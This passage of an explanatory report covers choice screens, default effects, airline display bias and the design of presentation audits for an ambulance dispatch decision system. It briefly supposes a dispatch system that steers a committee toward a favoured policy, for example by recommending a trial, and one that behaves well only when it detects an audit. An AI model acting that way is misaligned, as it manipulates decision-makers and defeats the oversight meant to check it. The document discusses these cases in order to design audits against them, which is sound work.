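The menu had a small effect on browser use. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, estimates that it reduced Internet Explorer's share by 2.1 percentage points over a year. Internet Explorer was losing users worldwide at the time, so he compared Europe with other rich countries to separate the menu's effect from the general decline.

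In March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act began to require similar choice screens on phones. Vasquez Duque used the same method and data on web traffic to estimate their effect by early 2025. Google's share of mobile searches fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from over 95%, and Chrome's share of browser use fell by 1.8 points. Firefox and Opera gained the most among browsers, each by less than half a point.

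Another study seems at first to contradict this. In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) compared daily Firefox use in the EU with that in 43 other countries. In April, they estimated that the screens had raised Firefox use by 113% on Apple devices and 12% on Android from 15 months after the rules took effect onward. They revised these figures to 91% and 13% in November, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Browser choice screens lifted Firefox usage in Europe, researchers find*.

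The two studies are compatible because Firefox started with so few users on phones. If it had 0.5% of the market on Apple devices, a 91% increase would add less than half a point, which is a large gain for Firefox but a small loss for Chrome or Safari. The Firefox study measures daily use directly, but its data came from Mozilla, which makes Firefox and employs two of its authors. The study also can't show which browsers the new users left. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* is less informative because it only counts how many people picked Firefox on the screens. Some of them would have installed it anyway, and others may have stopped using it.

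The difference between Apple and Android probably has several causes. Apple showed the screen to existing users when they opened Safari, while Google showed it mainly on new or reset devices. Akesson and colleagues estimated in April that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68% among Android users who saw the screen, so exposure explains much of the gap. Chrome also usually kept its place at the bottom of the Android home screen even when the user chose another browser. Apple's later version of the screen put the chosen browser in Safari's place and removed a "Not Now" button that had let people skip the choice. The data can't show how much each of these differences contributed.

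The data also can't isolate the effect of random order. Until August 2024, Android listed the five most popular browsers above seven others, shuffling each group separately. It then shuffled all 12 together. This change could have shown how much the top group gained from its position, but the published estimates measure the whole policy, which also removed a default and required people to choose.

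Vasquez Duque argues that most people kept Google and Chrome because they prefer them. If he is right, the choice screens changed little because there was little steering to remove. He contrasts these screens with interventions in Russia and Turkey, where Google's share of searches fell by more than ten points. Russia introduced a choice screen, but it also ended Google's exclusive agreements with phone makers, and Google faced a strong local rival, Yandex. Turkey had no choice screen. It stopped Google from requiring phone makers to make its search engine the default, and Huawei, a popular brand there, switched to Yandex. These cases suggest that changing a default affects behaviour more than offering a menu, though both countries differ from the EU in too many ways for a clean comparison.

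### A field experiment on search defaults

For an experiment in the United States, reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 desktop computer users and recorded their searches with a browser extension. They asked one group to choose a default search engine and helped them set it. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group switched to Microsoft's Bing.

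A second group was offered $10 to change their default search engine to Bing for two days, after which they were free to change it back. Among Google users, 81% accepted. Of those, 66% were using Bing after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. About 37% of all the Google users offered the money were therefore still using Bing after two months, compared with about 1% of those who had only been asked to choose.

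Inertia explains only part of this difference. In a survey at the end, 42% of those who had stayed with Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy to, but 38% said they preferred it. A third group provides better evidence that some people had changed their minds. Its members were paid to use Bing for two weeks and then had to choose a search engine without any payment. Of the 58% of Google users who accepted $10, a third chose to keep Bing. Because they had to make a choice, they didn't keep it through inertia, so their experience with Bing had probably persuaded them.

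A dispatch system that favours A could exploit both effects by recommending a short trial of A, which would sound cautious. When the trial ends, A will be the policy in force, the crews will be used to it, and the question may never return to the agenda. The ambulance service can keep the question from being forgotten by setting a date in advance for a new vote with no policy preselected. But the committee will still know A from experience and the others only from simulations. If the service wants trials, it should choose which policies to try without advice from the system, and preferably try more than one.

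Allcott and colleagues also used their results to simulate three rules for the US desktop market:

| Rule | Estimated change in market share | Effect on consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen when people first install Chrome | Bing gains 1.3 points | Modest benefit |
| Bing as the default on all browsers | Bing gains 39 points | Loss of $73 per person a year |
| Bing as the default at first, then a choice screen | Google loses 15 points | Almost none |

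The second rule has by far the largest effect on market shares and is also the worst for consumers, because many of them would keep using Bing despite strongly preferring Google. This is good evidence for banning defaults that the optimizing system sets. The model treats about a third of users as persistently inattentive, whereas the committee has to vote, so the 39 points are not an estimate for the committee.

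### Airline reservation screens

Travel agents in the 1980s were professionals, and the displays they used had a much clearer bias. American Airlines and United Airlines had installed their reservation systems, Sabre and Apollo, in travel agencies across the US. The systems listed other airlines' flights too, but ranked their owners' flights higher. The company that ran the search also ordered the results and profited from the choice, which makes this the closest commercial parallel to a dispatch system with a target. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display was the competitive reason for building Sabre.

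A 1982 study by American Airlines found that travel agents booked 92% of flights from the first screen and more than half from the first line. Other estimates from the period put the first screen's share at 70% to 90%. These figures don't isolate the effect of position, because the first screen also tended to hold the flights that best matched the customer's request. New York Air offers better evidence. It began flying between New York and Detroit in 1981, but its flights soon dropped to the bottom of Sabre's display, its bookings collapsed, and it abandoned the route. This is one airline on one route, with no comparison group, but it suggests that the agents' expertise did not protect them much from the influence of display order.

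In 1984, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, banned airline-owned reservation systems from using an airline's identity to rank flights in their main displays. The owners had to apply the same criteria to every airline and disclose them on request. They were required to sort the flights but had a good deal of freedom to decide how. A random order would have been useless to a travel agent looking for a morning flight.

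An airline that owned a reservation system could favour its own flights with a ranking rule that applied to every airline. Suppose a rival's connection takes 3 hours 50 minutes but involves a change of airline, while the owner's takes 4 hours 10 minutes and doesn't. A 30-minute penalty for changing airlines puts the owner's connection first. The penalty favours any airline with a large network of its own, as the owners had. Airlines also filled the screen through code-sharing, in which two airlines sell seats on the same flight under their own flight numbers. A single flight could then take up several lines and push competitors onto the next screen, much as near-copies of A could crowd a list of dispatch policies. European rules limited such flights to two listings.

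Even after 1984, agencies that used Sabre booked American more often than other agencies did. Bookings alone can't show whether the cause was any remaining bias in the display, the commissions that American paid, or its tendency to install Sabre in cities where it already had the most flights.

The US ban on display bias ended in July 2004, by which time the airlines had sold their stakes in the reservation systems and many travellers were booking online. In 2016, the Department of Transportation adopted a narrower rule against undisclosed bias. The European Union has had its own code since 1989. It relaxed the code in 2009 but kept the requirement for a neutral main display.

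For the ambulance service, it matters who writes the sorting rule. "Sort by waiting time" leaves someone to decide whether to use the average or the longest wait, and whether to count calls that another service answers. If the dispatch system makes those decisions after it has found the policies, it has the same freedom as the airlines did.

### Trade-off curves for transplant policy

Transplant allocation is much closer to the dispatch decision, because policymakers choose one rule from a Pareto front and apply it to everyone. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues, who used US registry data to simulate hundreds of policies for distributing donor livers. The policies came from seven schemes with adjustable settings. One scheme ranked patients nationally by medical urgency, minus a penalty for their distance from the donor's hospital. For each policy, the researchers recorded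 total deaths, differences in access between regions, how far the livers travelled, and how ill the recipients were. They plotted the trade-offs. The plots showed which policies were dominated, and the researchers left the choice among the rest to the policy community.

The researchers' choice of schemes, settings and measures determined which points could appear on the curves. Somebody has to make such choices, and nothing suggests that the researchers made them to favour a particular policy. But Wang mentions no safeguard on the presentation, such as a separate presenter or a test of different charts.

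As with the lung policy, we can't tell how much the presentation mattered, because nobody recorded what the same policymakers would have chosen from a different chart. The evidence from ballots and browser menus doesn't help either, because it concerns the order of items in a list, and a curve has no first item and nothing to shuffle.

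## Audits that compare choices across presentations

Nobody knows whether the transplant curves influenced policymakers, because nobody showed similar policymakers a different chart. In a presentation audit, auditors show different displays to similar people and compare their choices to estimate the steering range across those displays.

### Running an audit

Suppose the ambulance service suspects that the memo accompanying the four dispatch policies favours A. Auditors could test it as follows:

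1. They fix the policies and scores, so that everyone chooses from the same A, B, C and D.
2. They prepare two versions of the memo that differ in one feature, such as the description of A. Both versions must contain the same information. If only one mentioned that A depends on a bridge reopening, people might have good reason to choose differently.
3. A random draw gives each participant one version, and everyone chooses alone.
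4. The auditors compare A's share of the choices in the two groups.

Auditors should write down the target, the number of participants and the pass mark before the audit, so that nobody can pick them to suit the results.

The number of participants depends mostly on how small a difference matters. If A's shares in the two groups are p₁ and p₂, each version needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

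people. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)² and reflects two conventional standards. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions have the same effect, and the 0.842 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

| Difference in A's share | People per version |
|---|---|
| 20 points (40% and 60%) | 95 |
| 10 points (45% and 55%) | 390 |
| 5 points (47.5% and 52.5%) | 1,570 |
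| 2 points (49% and 51%), similar to first place on some ballots | 9,800 |

Halving the difference that auditors want to detect roughly quadruples the number of people they need. If they don't know which policy the system favours, they have to test all four and guard against the extra false alarms, which raises the number needed from 390 to about 550.

An audit that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. With 390 people per version and identical results in both groups, the 95% confidence interval extends 7 percentage points in each direction. To show that the difference is below 5 points, the auditors would need about 2,100 people per version, even if the memo had no effect.

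Comparing many presentations can make chance differences look like steering. If auditors tested all 24 orders of the four policies with 390 people each, A's highest and lowest shares would typically differ by about 10 percentage points by chance alone. Auditors can correct for this by retesting the two most extreme orders on new people.

### Who takes part

The simplest design tests each person on one version, but it needs many people. Showing each person both versions needs fewer, because it reveals whose choice changed. In the lottery experiment with scatterplots, people chose the ticket more likely to win 82% of the time when the decoys were near it and 67% of the time when the decoys were near the other ticket. To detect that difference, an audit would need about 260 people (130 per version) if each person chose once, but about 106 if each person chose twice, since 69% of the paired choices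 didn't change.

An audit that shows the same people both versions depends on them not remembering their first answer. Choices between lottery tickets are easy to forget, but someone who remembers choosing A last week may choose it again to be consistent, which hides the effect of the presentation. A longer delay makes this less likely but gives people more time to change their minds for other reasons. Auditors can allow for these problems by varying which version participants see first, with half seeing each, and by showing another group the same version twice to measure how often people change their answers when the presentation stays the same.

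Independent reviewers, such as dispatch managers from other cities, would resemble the committee much more closely than online volunteers do, but they are scarce. With 24 reviewers, 12 per version, an audit can reliably detect only differences of about 50 points or more. A better plan is to have 40 reviewers each judge 20 past decisions, half in each version. This gives 800 choices, about as many as are needed to detect a 10-point difference, although they provide less information if some reviewers are much more easily influenced than others. This plan also measures how the system's displays usually affect people, which may differ from the effect of the display for this year's decision.

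The committee is too small to test whether the order of the options affects its own members' choices. Suppose four of its eight members see A first and the other four see B first. The result is statistically significant only if all four members of one group choose A and nobody in the other group does. If seeing A first raised each member's chance of choosing it from 40% to 60%, this would happen in fewer than 2% of meetings. The service therefore has to run the audit on other people before the meeting. Even a good audit can't establish whether the display changed this committee's decision.

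Auditors could also recruit mock committees. In the earlier example of nine independent voters, a 20-point effect on each member became a 47-point effect on the majority. Detecting the majority effect would take 30 to 40 mock committees, or roughly 300 people, compared with 190 people tested alone. The extra people are probably worth recruiting, because mock committees would also show how discussion changes the effect.

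### Rankings that survive every presentation

When an audit finds that choices depend on the presentation, the service still needs to know what people want. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep only the rankings that hold under every presentation. Policy A ranks above policy D if a person never chooses D when A is available, whatever the order, the default or the other policies on the list.

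If a committee member chooses whichever of A and B comes first, and never chooses C or D, then A and B both rank above C and D, but neither ranks above the other. The service can safely drop C and D for this member, but the order in which it displays A and B determines which one the member chooses.

Bernheim and Rangel assume that the person would choose something from any list, and that every finite list of options counts as evidence. They prove that the surviving rankings never form a cycle, even if the person's choices do. For example, a member might pick A over C, C over B and B over A in pairs, but pick A from a list of all three. A ranks above C because the member never chooses C when A is available, and C ranks above B because the member never chooses B when C is available. A and B remain unranked because the member chooses B from the pair and A from the full list.

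Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice the person made. However, each extra presentation can remove rankings but never add any. If a single bizarre display gets the member to choose D, A can no longer rank above D. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow analysts to exclude choices made under confusing or manipulative conditions, preferably for objective reasons. The service should decide on those exclusions before the audit, or the system's supplier could dismiss any inconvenient result as the product of a confusing display.

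### Estimating what consistent people prefer

This method requires knowing what the same person would choose under each presentation. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to learn something from an audit in which each person sees only one. Their method is for choices between two options and makes four assumptions:

- The presentation doesn't change which option a person prefers.
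- People see one presentation or the other at random.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both presentations prefers that option.
- The presentation influences everyone it affects in the same direction.

Suppose 60% of people choose A over B when the form has A ticked in advance, and 30% do when it has B ticked. Under the last assumption, anyone who chooses the unticked option would choose it whichever option was ticked.

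| Type of person | Share | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A either way | 30% | A's share when B is ticked |
| Chooses B either way | 40% | B's share when A is ticked |
| Chooses whichever is ticked | 30% | Everyone else |

Consistent people, who choose the same option whichever one is ticked, make up 70% of the total, and 43% of them (30/70) prefer A. A system that ticks A can therefore give it a 60% majority even though most consistent people prefer B.

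The preferences of the other 30% are unknown, so the share of everyone who prefers A could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Assuming that these people resemble the consistent ones would be risky. In data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found that employees' preference for enrolling was strongly related to their sensitivity to the default. Auditors can narrow the range by comparing consistent and inconsistent people with similar backgrounds, or by giving a random half of the participants more time. The extra time reveals some people's preferences if it makes them consistent without changing what they want.

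The last assumption fails if some people reject whatever is ticked. Suppose 10% do. The same results would then mean that 20% always choose A, 30% always choose B and 40% follow the tick, so 40% of consistent people prefer A, not 43%. Goldin and Reck prove that this error always makes the estimate too close to an even split.

The failure is more serious when the results are evenly matched. If A gets 55% of choices when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, the method gives an estimate that 90% of people are consistent and evenly divided between the two options. But the results would be the same if 55% of people always picked whichever option came first and 45% always picked whichever came second, in which case nobody would be consistent.

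The third assumption fails if both presentations share a bias, because an audit can detect only the effects of features that it varies. For example, if both versions of the memo play down the 14-minute wait, people may consistently choose A because they have misunderstood it.

Goldin and Reck also point out that randomizing the wording pulls the average vote towards 50%, which matters if a proposal needs more than a simple majority. Suppose 60% of voters are consistent, 70% of them support a proposal, and the rest of the electorate votes whichever way the wording favors. With each wording on half the ballots, support averages 62%, so the proposal fails if it needs two-thirds, even though 70% of consistent voters support it.

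### Different paths through the same decision

When a system presents options through a series of questions, auditors should also vary the order of the questions. The Even Swaps method, for example, simplifies a choice by asking people to trade one objective for another until the options differ in only one respect. *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method* (Lahtinen and Hämäläinen, 2016) reports an experiment in which different paths through the questions systematically led to different results.

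For example, suppose a committee member choosing between the dispatch policies values cutting the wait from 14 minutes to 8 as much as saving 10.5 lives. The member should then narrowly prefer B to A. But suppose the member, like many people, also gives extra weight to whatever a question asks them to give up, in this case 20% more.

- If the software improves A's wait to 8 minutes and asks how many lives the member would give up in return, the answer is 8.75. The adjusted A saves 51.25 lives with the same wait as B, which saves 50, so A wins.
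- If it lengthens B's wait to 14 minutes and asks how many extra lives would make up for that, the answer is 12.6. The adjusted B saves 62.6 lives with the same wait as A, which saves 60, so B wins.

A dispatch system that chooses which question to ask can therefore determine which option wins. Asking both questions and averaging the answers gives about 10.7 lives, which correctly favours B.

But averaging works only if the two answers are biased in opposite directions. People also tend to overweight the objective they use as the unit of measurement, which is lives in both questions. If this leads the member to give lives 30% more weight, the answers fall to 6.7 and 9.7, and A wins with either answer or their average.

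Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin, in *A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis*, list averaging among existing remedies and propose several others. One is to measure every trade-off against an extra attribute on which all the options are equal, so that no real objective gets the added weight. Another is to compare every option with an imaginary one in the middle. In simulations, the standard method gave the same result as an unbiased process 86% of the time, compared with 92% to 98% for the improved methods. The best one needed about twice as many questions. The researchers specified the simulated people's biases, so real people may benefit less.

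### Auditing AI choosers

If the Pareto front contains 300 policies, the service may ask an AI model to shortlist six. The order and wording of the 300 could then affect the model's shortlist before any person sees the options. Auditors can test the model the same way they test people, and much more cheaply, because each new session starts with no memory of the last.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES that shows eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings and labels. All three models they tested in detail favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the left column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. A product that Claude chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be chosen about five times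 as often in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position hardly reduced the effect, and position still affected their choices when they received a plain data list instead of a web page.

The effect of order seems to depend on how close the options are. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between pairs of products. Order significantly affected the choices of four models when the products had different customer ratings, and of 13 when the ratings were equal. Most of those 13 favoured the product they viewed second. Thirty people who chose between the pairs with different ratings showed an order effect of 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

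Policies on a Pareto front are rarely equal on any one objective, but none is better than another on all of them, so the order in which they are listed may affect the choice there too. A model may also choose based on a single objective. When Cherep and colleagues told models that the user was on a tight budget or valued high ratings, that preference largely determined the choice. A service that mentions saving lives in its request could therefore get a shortlist that leaves out every policy with short waits.

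*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, October 2026) reports a larger audit. In 14,976 trials, GPT-4o chose the first of two products 56.3% of the time. Yet in Cherep and colleagues' matched pairs, GPT-4o favoured the product it viewed second. Buecheler and colleagues put both products in a single prompt, whereas Cherep and colleagues put them on separate web pages. An audit of the dispatch shortlist should therefore use exactly the same format as the real task.

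Buecheler and colleagues also show that counting choices can hide differences in how strongly wording affects a model. They added a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time in six tests, but the price increases needed to offset the sentences ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Auditors of the shortlist could similarly lower the number of lives A saves until a flattering description no longer gets it chosen. They could then report that the description is worth, say, three lives a year, which a committee would find easier to judge than a percentage of choices.

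Averages can also mislead. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, chose the first option in about 97% of trials. If each product appears first equally often, such a model chooses each one about half the time and looks indifferent between them, even though position determines almost all of its choices.

Large numbers of trials can also give a false sense of precision. Each of Buecheler and colleagues' tests repeated the same six pairs of products, so even thousands of trials show much more about how the model treats those pairs than about how it would treat others. The service should test many different Pareto fronts. It should also retest after every update, because these audits mostly covered older models and a model's habits can change abruptly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top one. Allouah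 and colleagues suggest publishing a profile of each model's habits, which would let a service check for known biases before choosing a model.

### Setting the tolerated difference

Almost any change to a display will affect somebody, so an audit needs a limit on how much influence is acceptable. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose an influence budget for AI systems that interact with people over time. The budget caps the difference between people's preferences and what they would have been under a baseline system, both at each step and summed over all steps.

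For the dispatch system, the baseline could be a plain table in random order. Suppose the service caps the difference at 2 points per meeting and 5 points in total. A lasting shift of 2 points would stay within the first cap, but it would count again at every meeting and exceed the second cap at the third meeting. Counting the shift each time makes sense for a system that a committee uses every year, because small shifts that persist can matter as much as a large one.

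Kanwal and Tran leave the size of the caps and the choice of baseline open, since both depend on value judgements. The service or a regulator should make those judgements, because a supplier could pick a baseline that already favours A. Whoever sets the caps should also consider the effect on the committee's vote, not just on each member. In an evenly divided committee of nine, a difference of 5 percentage points in each member's chance of choosing A changes the chance of a majority for A by about 12 points.

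### Untested displays and systems that detect audits

An audit that compares two memos gives little evidence about a third. The simplest solution is to restrict the system to templates that auditors have tested, where it fills in only the scores. An adviser that writes a new answer to every question can't work this way. Auditors can sample its real conversations instead, but they may miss rare steering. If the adviser steers people in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no examples.

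A system might also behave well only when it detects an audit. Until 2015, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during the tests. For a written display, the service can avoid this problem by testing the same pages that the committee will receive. The system can't change the pages after submitting them, so recognising a test wouldn't help it.

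A conversational adviser is harder to audit because it responds to each person. Auditors can make test sessions look like real ones and compare them with logs from actual use. If the adviser praises A more often in the logs than in the tests, it may be detecting the tests, although real committee members may also ask different questions. When auditors can't rule out detection, the service should rely more on restrictions on the adviser, such as allowing it to answer factual questions but not to compare policies.

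### After a failed audit

If the display fails the audit before the meeting, the committee shouldn't see it. The service should have a replacement ready, such as a plain table prepared by a separate presenter, with the options in random order and no default. Auditors can then vary one feature of the failed display at a time to find the cause. If the cause is the order of the options, randomizing it may be enough, but if the system wrote misleading descriptions, the service should also check the system's scores and look for policies the system left out.

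The supplier shouldn't be able to keep repeating the audit until the system passes. If a display whose true effect is exactly at the limit has a 2.5% chance of passing each time, it has a 22% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The service should therefore require the supplier to explain what has changed, test the new version on new people, and count every attempt when it judges the result.

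If the committee has already voted, the margin affects how likely it is that the display changed the outcome. Suppose the audit finds that the display raised each member's chance of choosing A by 10 percentage points, or about one vote in a committee of nine. An 8–1 vote for A would very probably have gone the same way without the display, but a 5–4 vote might not have. Showing the same members a neutral table may not undo the influence, because they have already heard the case for A and may have defended it in public. After a close vote, it would be better for a different group to decide from the neutral table, or to apply a selection rule that the service wrote down before the search.
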